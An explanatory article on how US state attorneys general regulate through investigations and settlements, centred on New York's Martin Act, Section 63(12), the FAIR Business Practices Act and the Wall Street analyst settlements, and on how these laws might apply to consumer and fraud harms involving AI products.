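# Regulation by prosecutor: state attorneys general, AI harms and the New York precedent

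## What is regulation by prosecutor?

Regulation by prosecutor means setting rules for business conduct through investigations and settlements rather than legislation or agency rulemaking. A law enforcement office investigates a company, concludes that it has broken the law, and offers to settle if the company pays and changes its conduct. Other companies read the terms and may change their conduct too, although no legislature voted on those terms. In the United States, state attorneys general (AGs) do most of this, and the best-known example is the New York AG's use of the method on Wall Street firms in the early 2000s. Interest has revived as federal agencies pull back from consumer and financial enforcement, a retreat that the law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes in *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026). It is still unclear whether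 the method can also deal with the consumer and fraud harms that come with AI.

### The state attorney general

An AG is a state's chief legal officer, who advises state agencies, represents the state in court and sues on the public's behalf. The National Association of Attorneys General counts 56, one for each state, the District of Columbia and five territories. Voters elect the AG in 43 states. The governor appoints the AG in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses in Maine, and the state supreme court chooses in Tennessee. Someone who reports a scam may get help with mediation, or money back from a later settlement, but the AG represents the state and does not act as that person's private lawyer.

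The word "prosecutor" is slightly misleading. *State Attorneys General* (Lama, 2019), a presentation by the association's deputy director, says that local district attorneys handle most crime and that local prosecutors work inside the AG's office only in Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island. Elsewhere the AG may have little criminal jurisdiction. New York's AG, for instance, can prosecute only in situations listed in statutes, such as when the governor asks.

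AGs mostly bring civil suits. In a criminal case, the state must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt and can ask for prison. In a civil case, it usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not, and it asks for money and court orders. Carter (2018), in *Consumer Protection in the States*, a 50-state review for the nonprofit National Consumer Law Center, gives several reasons why consumer cases should be civil: much consumer fraud is not a crime, police have few resources for non-violent offences, and a conviction may punish the offender without refunding anybody.

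Unlike most plaintiffs, an AG has the power to investigate before suing. Most offices can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. Stempson (2018), in *Consumer Protection*, a chapter of the AGs' own manual, explains that many can use it to require documents, sworn statements and written answers to questions. The AG can therefore read a company's internal email before deciding whether to file anything, and the company has to bargain knowing that. The size of the office limits how much an AG can investigate. Stempson reported that consumer protection divisions ranged from two people to 45.

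### How a UDAP statute works

The AG's main tool is the state's law against unfair or deceptive acts and practices, known as a UDAP statute. The federal government banned such practices in 1938, in the Federal Trade Commission Act, but for decades few states had an agency to enforce a similar law. In the 1970s and 1980s, states passed statutes that borrowed from the federal act but also gave enforcement power to a state agency, usually the AG, and let consumers sue.

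State deception laws borrow from federal law, so the federal test for deception is a good guide to the state ones. The FTC (1983) set out the test's three parts in a policy statement to Congress. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead; the consumer must be acting reasonably in the circumstances; and the statement, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. Nobody has to show that a particular person was fooled. If a company aims its pitch at children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would take it. Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

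A practice can be unfair without being deceptive. In the Federal Reserve's summary, it is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Carter counted 45 states and the District of Columbia with a broad ban on deception that both consumers and a state agency could enforce, but only 39 states and the District with a comparable ban on unfair or unconscionable acts. New York's main statute covered only deception until 17 February 2026, when an amendment added "unfair" and "abusive" conduct (New York State Senate, *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful*, 2025). Only the AG can sue over the two new categories, but consumers can still sue over deception. *Businesses Beware* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026), a note to clients of the law firm Skadden, suggests that companies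 review their use of AI and algorithms in light of the change.

The main attraction of these statutes for a new technology is that a broad ban can cover AI without mentioning it. A state with a general prohibition can act against a new deceptive practice when it appears, while a state with a closed list has to wait for its legislature. Most states also do not require the AG to prove that the company acted knowingly or intentionally, though Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming were exceptions in Carter's review.

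If the AG wins, a court can order three main remedies.

- An injunction orders the company to stop the practice.
- Restitution returns the money to the people who lost it. Without it, a company could cheat until someone noticed, then stop and keep the proceeds.
- A civil penalty is a payment to the state on top of restitution. Without one, a company that gets caught merely ends up back where it started.

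The size of a penalty depends on what counts as one violation. New York's ceiling is $5,000 per violation, under the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023). If a company sells a chatbot to 10,000 New Yorkers with the same false claim, the ceiling is $50 million if a court counts each customer and $5,000 if it counts the claim once. The ceiling per violation also varies widely between states. In 2018 Maryland, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Tennessee allowed $1,000 for a first violation and Iowa allowed $40,000, while Rhode Island allowed no civil penalty.

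Some UDAP statutes are much weaker than they look. Court decisions in Michigan and Rhode Island left almost no consumer transactions covered, and Carter found seven more states that exempted most lenders. Twenty-one states exempted insurance companies. AGs can also use other laws, including some federal ones that Congress lets them enforce, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, but they usually start with the UDAP statute.

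### Four kinds of deal

Most of these cases end in an agreement. The form of the agreement decides what happens if the company later breaks it.

| Deal | What it is | Who can enforce it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance of discontinuance | A written promise to the AG to stop a practice, in place of a lawsuit | The AG, by suing; the breach itself is evidence that the company broke the law |
| Consent judgment | A settlement that a judge enters as a court order | The court, usually after the AG asks it to hold the company in contempt |
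| Deferred prosecution agreement | Criminal charges that a prosecutor files and then suspends, and drops if the company meets set conditions | The prosecutor, by reviving the charges |
| Memorandum of understanding | A signed agreement with no fixed legal form | Depends on its terms, and on whether the wording makes a binding contract |

Section 63(15) of New York's Executive Law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *General duties* (2025), lets the AG accept an assurance in place of any civil case the AG could bring to enforce a state law. Evidence that the company broke its promise is then prima facie proof that it violated the underlying law, meaning the proof suffices unless the company rebuts it. The AG still has to file that case, and consumers suing over the same conduct don't get this evidentiary advantage.

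A consent judgment is stronger because it is already a court order, so any breach disobeys the court. To get one, the state files a complaint, often on the same day as the settlement. When many AGs settle together, Stempson notes, each state normally files its own settlement in its own courts unless a federal agency has joined or a federal court has some other reason to take the case.

Deferred prosecution requires criminal jurisdiction, so many AGs cannot use it in an ordinary consumer case. A memorandum of understanding is the loosest of the four. In a prominent AI example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) in October 2025. It concerned OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent. According to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization*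 (2025), OpenAI agreed to use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California. In return, the AG's office said it would not oppose the plan.

### How a settlement differs from a rule

To impose a rule on an industry, a federal agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments, and explains in writing why it chose the final text. Companies can ask a court to strike the rule down, and the judge will examine whether the agency's reasons support it. A valid rule binds every firm it covers, including firms that took no part in the process. State agencies follow broadly similar procedures.

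Lawyers for the two sides negotiate a settlement in private, and consumers, competitors and outside experts usually see the text only after the parties have signed. The document may state what the attorney general found, but nobody has to explain why the parties chose this remedy over another. A judge may never examine the terms of an assurance. A consent judgment does go before a judge, but both parties want it signed, so no one argues against it. The settlement binds only the company that agreed to it.

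Firms that are not party to a settlement may still adopt its terms. In 2002 AGs reached a settlement of nearly $500 million with Household Finance, a subprime mortgage lender. According to the AGs' own association, the National Association of Attorneys General, the settlement's limits on prepayment penalties helped set new standards across the lending industry. Barkow (2011), in *The Prosecutor as Regulatory Agency*, writes more generally that such agreements often decide complex questions about how businesses should operate, and asks whether prosecutors are the right people to decide them.

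AGs could in principle write rules instead. By Carter's count, 28 states and the District of Columbia gave a state agency power to make rules under the UDAP statute, but Mississippi and the District had never adopted a rule, Florida had repealed most of its rules in 1996, and North Dakota had only one, on retail price advertising.

### Four kinds of AI harm

"AI harm" covers cases with little in common legally. The differences that matter most to an AG are who did the wrong and what the state would have to prove. Here, "developer" means the company that builds a model, and "deployer" means the company that uses it in a product or in a decision that affects people.

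In one type of case, a developer or deployer falsely claims that its system is more accurate, safer or more capable than it is. This is ordinary deception, and the attorney general's job is to compare what the company said with what the product does. In September 2024, Texas settled such a case with Pieces Technologies, a healthcare technology company, under the state's deceptive trade practices act, according to a notice on the legal news site JD Supra.

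Some complaints are about a product that harms its user, such as a companion chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager to hurt himself. An attorney general can call this unfair if the injury is substantial and the user could not reasonably avoid it. It may also be deceptive, since the FTC has treated selling hazardous products without adequate disclosure as misleading. Many cases will combine a harmful product with a false claim that it was safe.

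Some lenders, insurers, landlords and employers use AI models to help decide who gets a loan, a policy, a flat or a job. The person turned down may never learn that a model was involved, and may not be a customer of the company that built it. The deployer is the obvious defendant. The UDAP exemptions for lenders and insurers matter most in these cases, and anti-discrimination laws may fit better than consumer law.

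**Fraud by third parties using AI.** A criminal might clone a grandchild's voice to ask for bail money, or generate a fake video of a celebrity selling an investment. The fraud is plainly illegal whatever tool the criminal used. It is unsettled how much responsibility falls on the company whose tool made the voice or video, or on the platform, phone carrier or bank that the scam passed through.

### Five tests for a main enforcement route

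Enforcement by state attorneys general could be useful without being the main way to regulate AI harms. To be the main way, it would have to do most of the regulating if nobody else stepped in, which is a harder standard to meet. Five tests follow from that standard.

1. It reaches the harm. The law has to cover the conduct, and the enforcer has to be able to bring the responsible person or company before a court, wherever they are.
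2. It gets the facts. For AI these include internal test results, records of what a product told its users, and complaints the company received. The enforcer also needs staff who can make sense of them.
3. It changes conduct across an industry. A refund from one company is welcome but does not meet this test. The evidence to look for is a change in products or practices at firms that signed nothing.
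4. It acts in time. Carter values injunctions because they let a state shut down a practice before it hurts more people. The relevant period runs from the first visible harm to the day the conduct stops, which may be long after the AG announces a case.
5. It answers to someone. An elected AG answers to the voters and an appointed one to whoever made the appointment, as the government relations firm MultiState notes. Courts are another check, and so is the chance for people outside the negotiation to see the terms and object to them.

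## What powers does New York's attorney general have?

New York's AG relies mainly on four laws. The Martin Act covers fraud involving securities. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law covers repeated fraud or illegality in any kind of business, and sections 349 and 350 of the General Business Law cover deceptive practices and false advertising. The Martin Act is the most unusual, mainly because of the powers it gives the AG before filing a lawsuit.

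### Investigating under the Martin Act

The legislature passed the Martin Act in 1921, twelve years before Congress passed the first major federal securities law. The act covers the sale, promotion and advertising of stocks, bonds, commodities and other investments within or from New York. Courts read "securities" broadly. *The Investigative Authority of the New York Attorney General*, a guide by Jones Day, a law firm that defends companies, gives a stake in a property venture and a portfolio of collectible coins as examples.

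Section 352 of New York's General Business Law, which the State Senate publishes as *Investigation by attorney-general*, lets the AG open an inquiry "either upon complaint or otherwise", without a judge's approval. The AG can then demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and chooses whether to do so in secret or in public. A witness who discloses what happened in a secret inquiry commits a misdemeanor, under the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 352*. Jones Day adds that some courts have denied witnesses the right to bring a lawyer or see a transcript. A company may therefore not know what its own staff have told the AG.

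Section 354 gives the AG a public route to use between deciding to sue and filing suit. The New York State Senate's *Examination of witnesses and preliminary injunction* sets out the procedure.

1. The AG applies in writing to a justice of the supreme court, which in New York is the trial court. The application need only state a belief that a person's testimony is material and necessary.
2. The judge orders that person to testify or produce documents. The statute makes it the judge's "duty" to grant the order.
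3. The judge can add a preliminary injunction, which may restrain the company before anyone has sued it. On this point the judge does have discretion.
4. The witness testifies before a judge or a referee, and the signed testimony goes on file with the county clerk.

The company gets no hearing before the judge signs the order. Nixon Peabody's *Martin Act Investigatory Tools* calls the public investigation the AG's "ultimate weapon", but says the AG must show a reasonable basis for suspecting a violation, citing a 2019 case against the cryptocurrency company iFinex. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, set another limit in *First Energy Leasing Corp. v. Attorney-General* (1986), holding that an AG who chooses section 354 can question witnesses only before a judge or referee, and cannot fall back on the looser rules of section 352.

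### Liability without intent

In an ordinary fraud suit, the victim must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, that the victim relied on it, and that the victim lost money. The Martin Act dropped all three requirements, as Epstein explains in *Regulatory Enforcement Under New York's Martin Act* (2018). The Court of Appeals confirmed in *State v. Rachmani Corp.* (1988) that the AG need not prove intent in a civil case. The statement must still be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

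Federal enforcers have to prove more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must show scienter, roughly a guilty state of mind, in its main type of fraud case, according to *A New "Sheriff of Wall Street"*, an analysis by the law firm Carlton Fields. Under the Martin Act, it is enough that the speaker could have discovered the truth with reasonable effort.

The AG can also bring criminal charges under the Martin Act, one of the exceptions to the office's limited criminal jurisdiction. Epstein, a law professor who wrote his article with funding from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks this power gave the office its bargaining power. An indicted financial firm can lose its licences and reputation before any trial. He argues that firms therefore accepted terms from Eliot Spitzer, the AG from 1999 to 2006, that were far more onerous than the fines a court could have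 imposed. Epstein objects to this method, though he accepts that many of the results were reasonable. The threat of indictment would probably put less pressure on an AI developer, which does not need a securities licence to operate.

### Section 63(12)

Section 63(12), which dates from 1956, lets the AG sue anyone who engages in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in any business, not only securities. "Fraud" here means conduct that tends to deceive or that creates an atmosphere conducive to fraud, and the AG does not have to prove intent. "Illegality" includes breaches of state, local and federal law, so the AG can base a case on rules that another body normally enforces.

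The "repeated" requirement is fairly easy to meet. In a 1977 case that Jones Day cites, 16 deceptive transactions out of 3,600 were enough. A customer service chatbot that misstated the refund policy in one conversation in 200 would slightly exceed that rate, and at a large company it could make the error thousands of times a week.

The AG can also use the section to ask for a quick injunction, though a company can appeal. In November 2015 the AG sued DraftKings and FanDuel, two fantasy sports websites, for allegedly taking illegal bets from New Yorkers. The trial judge ordered them to stop, but an appeals court suspended the order and both sites stayed open while the case continued.

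### Sections 349 and 350, and the FAIR Act

Sections 349 and 350 are New York's versions of the consumer protection laws found in every state. The AG can win an injunction, restitution and civil penalties without showing that anyone relied on the deception or lost anything. A consumer who sues has to show an injury, and can usually recover only actual damages or a fixed sum of $50 under section 349 or $500 under section 350. Sums this small rarely justify a lawsuit, so the AG's role matters more.

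These laws already apply to technology marketing. Lippes Mathias' *NY Attorney General Relies on General Business Law, False Advertising Rules* describes a $9.4 million settlement over misleading radio advertisements for a Google device. An AI company that advertises abilities its product lacks would face a similar case.

The FAIR Business Practices Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, added "unfair" and "abusive" practices to section 349 in the law's first major update in 45 years. Arnold & Porter's *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act, Expanding State Enforcement Power* (2026) notes that the Act also removed a requirement that the conduct be "consumer-oriented", which had limited the AG's cases. An earlier version of the bill would have let consumers sue over the new categories too, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

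The word "abusive" comes from federal consumer finance law. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act* traces the change to recommendations from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Under the federal standard, a practice is abusive if it materially interferes with people's ability to understand a product's terms, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of their lack of understanding, their inability to protect their own interests, or their reasonable reliance on the company.

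Several AI practices should now be easier to challenge:

- A companion chatbot encourages a distressed user to hurt himself. The AG can now call this unfair without having to find a false safety claim.
- A chatbot builds an emotional attachment with a lonely or very young user and then uses it to sell upgrades. This looks closer to "abusive" than to "deceptive", since every statement in the sales pitch may be true.
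- A company uses a model to set individual prices or to make cancelling a subscription difficult. Crowell & Moring's *Raising the Bar* (2025) tells companies to review their pricing and automatic renewals for this reason.
- A vendor sells an unreliable AI tool to small businesses. The AG no longer has to show that the conduct was aimed at consumers.

The attorney general would still have to prove each case, and the courts have had little time to decide how broadly the new wording applies. An unfairness case over a chatbot would probably depend on whether the chatbot caused the injury and whether its benefits to other users outweigh that injury.

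### From subpoena to settlement

A company that receives a subpoena must first preserve its documents. Jones Day advises the company's lawyers to call the AG's office, find out what the inquiry is about, and try to narrow the requests and extend the deadline. If that fails, the company can ask a judge to quash or modify the subpoena. The AG then has to show some factual basis for the inquiry and a reasonable connection between the documents and its subject. This standard is easy to meet, but the Court of Appeals has struck down regulators' demands for all of a company's books and records.

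The AG's staff then read the documents, question witnesses and decide whether the evidence supports a case. If it does, the two sides may negotiate, and the company can sign an assurance of discontinuance or agree to a court order. If the company refuses both, the AG has to sue or drop the matter.

In November 2020 Robert Kramer, chief executive of Emergent BioSolutions, set up a plan to sell his shares in the drug company, which had a contract to make a COVID-19 vaccine. According to Letitia James, the current AG, he already knew of serious manufacturing problems unknown to investors, and he made more than $10.1 million from the sales. After an inquiry into the company, James announced a Martin Act suit against Kramer on 15 January 2026, along with a settlement with Emergent, which had approved his plan.

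Emergent agreed to pay $900,000, accept an injunction and tighten its policy on executives' share sales. For three years it must also send the AG a quarterly report naming any director or senior officer who adopts, changes or ends a trading plan. The SEC had investigated the same conduct and chosen not to bring insider trading charges. The conduct terms show how closely the AG can supervise a company after a settlement. But they came more than five years after Kramer set up his plan, a very long time in the life of an AI product.

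### Where the courts set limits

The AG can sue to protect the state's people under the doctrine of *parens patriae*, but must show a public interest separate from that of any particular private party. The Court of Appeals considered the doctrine in *People v. Grasso* (2008), which concerned the pay of a former head of the New York Stock Exchange. Judges still disagree about how much proof of a separate interest the AG needs, and about how far the requirement applies when a statute such as section 63(12) authorises the suit.

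The state easily opened an inquiry into Exxon but failed to prove its case at trial in 2019. Eric Schneiderman, a later AG, began by investigating whether the oil company had misled the public about climate change. According to Epstein, he changed his legal theory several times and ended up arguing that Exxon had misled investors by overvaluing its reserves.

The civil fraud case against Donald Trump has been the most severe test of section 63(12). James began investigating his company in March 2020, after his former lawyer Michael Cohen told Congress that Trump inflated the value of his assets. She went to court that August to enforce her subpoenas. Her staff reviewed millions of pages and interviewed more than 65 witnesses before she sued in 2022, alleging that Trump had given banks and insurers false statements of his wealth. After an 11-week trial, the judge ordered the defendants to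 pay about $464 million, including interest, and restricted their business activities in New York.

In August 2025 an appeals court threw out the whole payment. The five judges of the Appellate Division, First Department, wrote three opinions in *People v Trump* (2025), none with a majority. Two judges upheld the finding of fraud but considered the payment an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment. Two others wanted a new trial on some of the transactions, and joined the order only so that the parties could appeal. The fifth would have dismissed the case.

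Four of the five judges therefore agreed that the AG had the power to sue, even though the lenders had not complained. The lead opinion reasoned that a satisfied customer may have no incentive to object to a fraud that damages the wider market. That reasoning could help an AG sue an AI vendor that gave business clients inflated accuracy figures, since the clients may be content or may not have noticed. The judges also agreed that the AG had to prove the false statements were material, which James's office had disputed. The ruling on the payment is less favorable to AGs, because a company could use it to attack any large award in a case where the AG cannot identify people who lost money.

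Both sides appealed. AP's *New York attorney general asks court to reinstate President Trump's massive civil* (2025) reported James's attempt to restore the payment. In April 2026 Trump asked the Court of Appeals to overturn the fraud finding as well. His lawyers cited a blog post in which Cohen wrote that he had felt "compelled and coerced" to give the testimony James wanted, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Appeals Civil Fraud Ruling, Citing Former Lawyer's Testimony Doubts* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump seeks to wipe away entire New York civil fraud judgement* reported that the restrictions on Trump's business activities are on hold during the appeal. The Court of Appeals does not appear to have ruled yet, more than six years after the investigation began.

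### What is peculiar to New York

Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York Expands Consumer Protection Law Giving the AG Broader Powers* (2026) describes the old section 349 as one of the narrower state consumer protection statutes and says the FAIR Act brings New York into line with most states. California's Unfair Competition Law already covered unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's attorney general can base a case on a breach of another law, much as New York's can under section 63(12). Florida's statute also covers unfair and deceptive practices. The Texas statute concentrates on false, misleading or deceptive acts, so New York's ban is now broader as written.

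The larger difference is in securities. California, Florida and Texas each have a separate state agency that leads securities regulation. In New York the AG leads it, with an unusually low burden of proof, the option of criminal charges, and section 354. An AG elsewhere could bring most of the same consumer cases against an AI company, but would find it harder to conduct an investigation like one under the Martin Act.

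### Can the Martin Act reach AI?

The attorney general (AG) can use New York's securities fraud law against deception involving AI when somebody is selling an investment. Suppose a start-up tells investors that its model reads medical scans without human help, when contractors check every result. If the company sells shares within or from New York, the AG can treat the claim as securities fraud. In a civil case, the founders' belief in the product would not be a defence if they could have discovered the truth with reasonable effort. The same law applies to a criminal who uses a fake video of a celebrity to sell a worthless investment, but the AG would first have to find the criminal.

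Safety claims are harder to pursue. An AI developer might tell investors that it tests every model thoroughly before release while its internal records show otherwise. An AG could subpoena those records and argue that the discrepancy would matter to a reasonable investor. The Exxon inquiry took a similar approach to climate risk, and its result suggests that investor protection may be a poor way to address harm that mostly falls on other people. Jones Day suggests that a company could raise a free speech defence when an investigation moves from commercial claims into political debate, and AI developers' public statements about risk often combine the two.

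The AG can seek restitution of money gained through a fraudulent practice, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 353* sets out, but in a successful securities case that money would normally go to investors. A teenager harmed by a chatbot or a tenant rejected by a screening model would get nothing from it. To help them, the AG would have to use section 63(12) or the amended section 349, without the special procedure in section 354.

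## What did the New York settlements change?

New York's attorneys general had mostly left Wall Street's large firms to federal regulators until Eliot Spitzer took office in 1999. Over the next eight years Spitzer and his successor, Andrew Cuomo, investigated stock research, mutual funds, insurance broking and student lending, and settled with leading firms in each. The firms that settled changed their conduct, and the changes lasted longest where a federal agency or a legislature made them a rule for all firms.

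### The Merrill Lynch emails

A large investment bank earns fees from companies by selling their shares to the public and advising them on mergers. It also employs research analysts, who tell investors which shares to buy. If an analyst criticises a company, the bank may lose that company's business, so it has a reason to want flattering ratings.

Federal officials knew about this conflict before Spitzer acted on it. The SEC carried out special examinations in 1999 and reported its early findings to Congress in 2001, according to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by Congress's audit agency. Investors had begun to complain too. *The Triangle Shirtwaist Fire and The Merrill Lynch Analyst Ratings Scandal* (Lucas, 2007) describes Debasis Kanjilal, who put more than $500,000 into two technology stocks after reading reports by Henry Blodget, Merrill Lynch's star internet analyst. Kanjilal's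 lawyer alleged that Merrill had a reason to praise one of the stocks, InfoSpace, because the company was trying to buy one of Merrill's banking clients.

Spitzer's office used its Martin Act powers to get more than 100,000 pages of Merrill's internal documents. CNN/Money's *Merrill ordered to reform ratings* (2002) reported that the staff found an analyst calling InfoSpace a "piece of junk" on 20 October 2000, while Merrill was giving it a top "buy" rating. The shares closed at $21 that day and had fallen to about $1.50 by April 2002. An analyst used a cruder phrase about Excite@Home, an internet company that had Merrill's second-highest rating and later went bankrupt. In another email, Blodget complained about clients' threats and "temper-tantrums", and warned that his team would start rating companies as it saw them, regardless of the effect on the bank's other business.

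The Martin Act did not require Spitzer to prove intent, but these emails suggested that the analysts did not believe their own ratings, which would have been strong evidence even in an ordinary fraud case.

### From court order to settlement in 43 days

On 8 April 2002 Spitzer announced that a state judge, Martin Schoenfeld, had signed an order requiring Merrill to tell customers about its banking ties with the companies it rated and to explain its ratings (AccessWDUN, 2002). Merrill called Spitzer's conclusions "just plain wrong" and said the emails were fragments of a normal debate among analysts. It was also angry that the Martin Act had given it no chance to contest the allegations first, though it won a 72-hour stay.

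Ten days later Merrill agreed to the disclosures. CNN/Money's *Merrill agrees to disclosure* (2002) reports that the firm would post its banking fees online by 24 April and include them in its research reports by 3 June. It would also publish the percentage of companies with each rating, both overall and among companies that had paid it fees, so that investors could compare the two. The first online list named 640 corporate clients. The two sides still disagreed about money and whether Merrill would admit wrongdoing.

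Meanwhile, Merrill's share price was falling. It closed at $53.45 on the day of the announcement, and InvestmentNews' *At a glance* recorded a drop of 11.3% over that week. By 24 April it was $44.65. The Los Angeles Times' *Giuliani Working for Merrill Lynch* (2002) quoted Prudential Securities analyst David Trone, who estimated that the affair had taken $4.4 billion off the firm's market value. He thought investors had overreacted, but he put the possible cost of fines, lawsuits and lost customers at $2 billion. Merrill hired Rudolph Giuliani, the former mayor and federal prosecutor, to help it negotiate.

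On 21 May, Merrill agreed to a $100 million settlement, with $48 million going to New York and the rest shared among the other states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. People familiar with Spitzer's position had said that he wanted an acknowledgement of wrongdoing and as much as $250 million in fines and restitution. He got no admission and no restitution. *Merrill Fined $100 Million Over Bullish Stock Advice* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) notes that the sum was less than a fifth of Merrill's profit for the previous year, and quotes Spitzer's explanation that admitting liability would have been "a death warrant for the company". Merrill did apologise for some of the emails. Investors who wanted their money back had to sue, but they could use the published emails.

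The conduct terms were more demanding than the fine. Merrill had to stop its bankers from having any say in analysts' pay and set up a committee to approve every rating. When it stopped covering a company, it had to say so and explain why, because an old "buy" rating could otherwise remain in place after the analyst had stopped following the stock. It also agreed to monitor electronic messages between bankers and analysts and to accept a compliance monitor for a year, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

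Spitzer wanted these terms to become a template. He advised the other firms under subpoena to read their own emails and come in for a talk. On the day Merrill settled, Goldman Sachs appointed a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as an ombudsman to protect its analysts' independence. Goldman was reportedly under investigation too, but it had not signed an agreement.

### The Global Research Analyst Settlement

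The Merrill deal annoyed some members of Congress, who thought a state official was doing the SEC's job. But the SEC, the state regulators and the industry's own supervisory bodies formed a joint task force to investigate the other banks. They reached an outline deal in December 2002 and announced final terms on 28 April 2003 with ten firms, including Merrill, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Credit Suisse First Boston and Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners joined in 2004 on much the same terms.

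NASAA's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), a joint announcement from the regulators, divides the money into four parts.

| Payment | Amount | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | $487.5 million | Shared, with the row below, between the states and funds for customers |
| Disgorgement (giving up profits from the misconduct) | $387.5 million | As above |
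| Independent research | $432.5 million | Outside research firms, whose reports the banks had to offer customers for five years |
| Investor education | $80 million | A national fund and state regulators |

The settlement came to just under $1.4 billion. The penalties and disgorgement included the $100 million that Merrill had already agreed to pay. Half of the remaining $775 million went into funds for customers who had bought the shares in question, which the Merrill deal had not provided. The most serious charge was that Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill and Salomon had published fraudulent research. The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges. Blodget also settled for $4 million and Jack Grubman of Salomon for $15 million, and regulators barred both from the industry.

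The SEC published a fact sheet with the conduct terms, which went well beyond what Merrill had accepted a year earlier:

- Each bank had to put research and investment banking in physically separate places, with separate managers, budgets and legal staff.
- Bankers could not evaluate analysts, influence their pay or choose which companies they covered.
- Analysts could not help to pitch for banking business or go on roadshows, the tours on which a company presents its shares to investors.
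- Every research report had to carry a conflict-of-interest warning on its first page.
- Each bank had to publish its analysts' ratings and price targets every quarter, so that anyone could check their record.
- An independent monitor, paid by the bank, had to review compliance 18 months after the court entered the judgment.

Although New York had started the case, the monitors reported to the SEC and two of the industry's own bodies, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange, rather than to the AG.

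### How the terms ended

Two sets of rules superseded the settlement. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limited bankers' role in supervising analysts and setting their pay. NASD and the stock exchange also wrote rules for all their members. The parties to the settlement had expected such rules, and agreed that if none had replaced a term within five years, the SEC would normally consent to changing it, unless it thought the change would harm the public interest.

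In 2009 the banks told the court that all the remaining terms should be removed. The SEC disagreed, and the two sides compromised. The SEC's *Court Approves Modifications to Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2010) describes the outcome. Judge William Pauley removed the ban on bankers influencing analysts' pay and the ban on analysts pitching for business, because industry rules now covered both. He kept the physical separation of bankers and analysts, and the rule that a compliance officer or lawyer had to chaperone any conversation in which a banker asked an analyst about a possible deal. He refused the banks' request to discuss general market trends without a chaperone.

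This left the twelve banks under both the settlement and the industry rules, while their competitors followed only the industry rules. GAO pointed out that investors got different protection depending on who had written the research. It recommended that the SEC formally consider whether to extend the remaining terms to every firm, and the SEC agreed to consider it.

The industry rules outlasted the settlement. In 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the successor to NASD, adopted Rule 2241, which covers the same conflicts but lets firms design more of the safeguards. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) describes the banks' complaint that the settlement still prohibited harmless contact, such as a banker asking an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call. On 5 December 2025 the SEC (2025) consented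 to ending the settlement's remaining terms, and the court has since approved.

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the decision, mainly because it ended compulsory chaperoning. Cook replies in *Time to Move On* that FINRA's rules cover more than 250 other firms that do some research. He also cites a proposed share sale in 2014, for which analysts at several of the settling banks solicited business improperly while the settlement was in force. Cook runs FINRA, so he is defending his own rules. His example shows that the settlement could not guarantee good behaviour, but it is little help in judging how much worse things might have been without chaperones.

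### Did the research improve?

The most useful study for judging regulation by prosecutor is by Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Michael Stegemoller, because it compared banks that had signed with banks that had not. Larocque (2017) summarises it in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*. The study measured how far each recommendation from 1998 to 2009 stood above or below the median rating of all analysts covering the same stock. It then tested whether analysts gave higher ratings to companies that had hired their employer to sell shares, issue debt or advise on a merger.

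Before the settlement, both the twelve banks that were later sanctioned and the other banks favoured their clients. Afterwards the bias at the sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81%, and it had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other banks, even though the new industry rules applied to them too. At the sanctioned banks, the bias that lingered came from analysts who had been there before the settlement, while new recruits showed none. The paper infers that these banks had changed their culture, hiring or training.

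This is good evidence that the settlement changed the firms that signed it, and fairly strong evidence against the idea that other firms will copy the terms. The study cannot separate the effects of the conduct terms and the public humiliation, since the same banks experienced both. If the humiliation caused most of the change, a rule applying the same terms to every firm would achieve less than the 81% figure suggests.

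Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, studied the settlement and the industry rules together. After the changes, many brokerages replaced their five ratings with three, typically buy, hold and sell. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the rules had "partially achieved their goal". The study does not show how much of this came from the settlement, because the rules were introduced at about the same time.

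Other measures are less favorable. Lucas cites an analysis in which "sell" ratings fell from 10.4% of the total in 2003 to 7.1% in September 2006, though analysts may have had fewer reasons to say "sell" in a rising market. Spitzer himself expected some backsliding. He compared his cases to watching another driver get a speeding ticket, after which people slow down for an exit or two and then speed up again.

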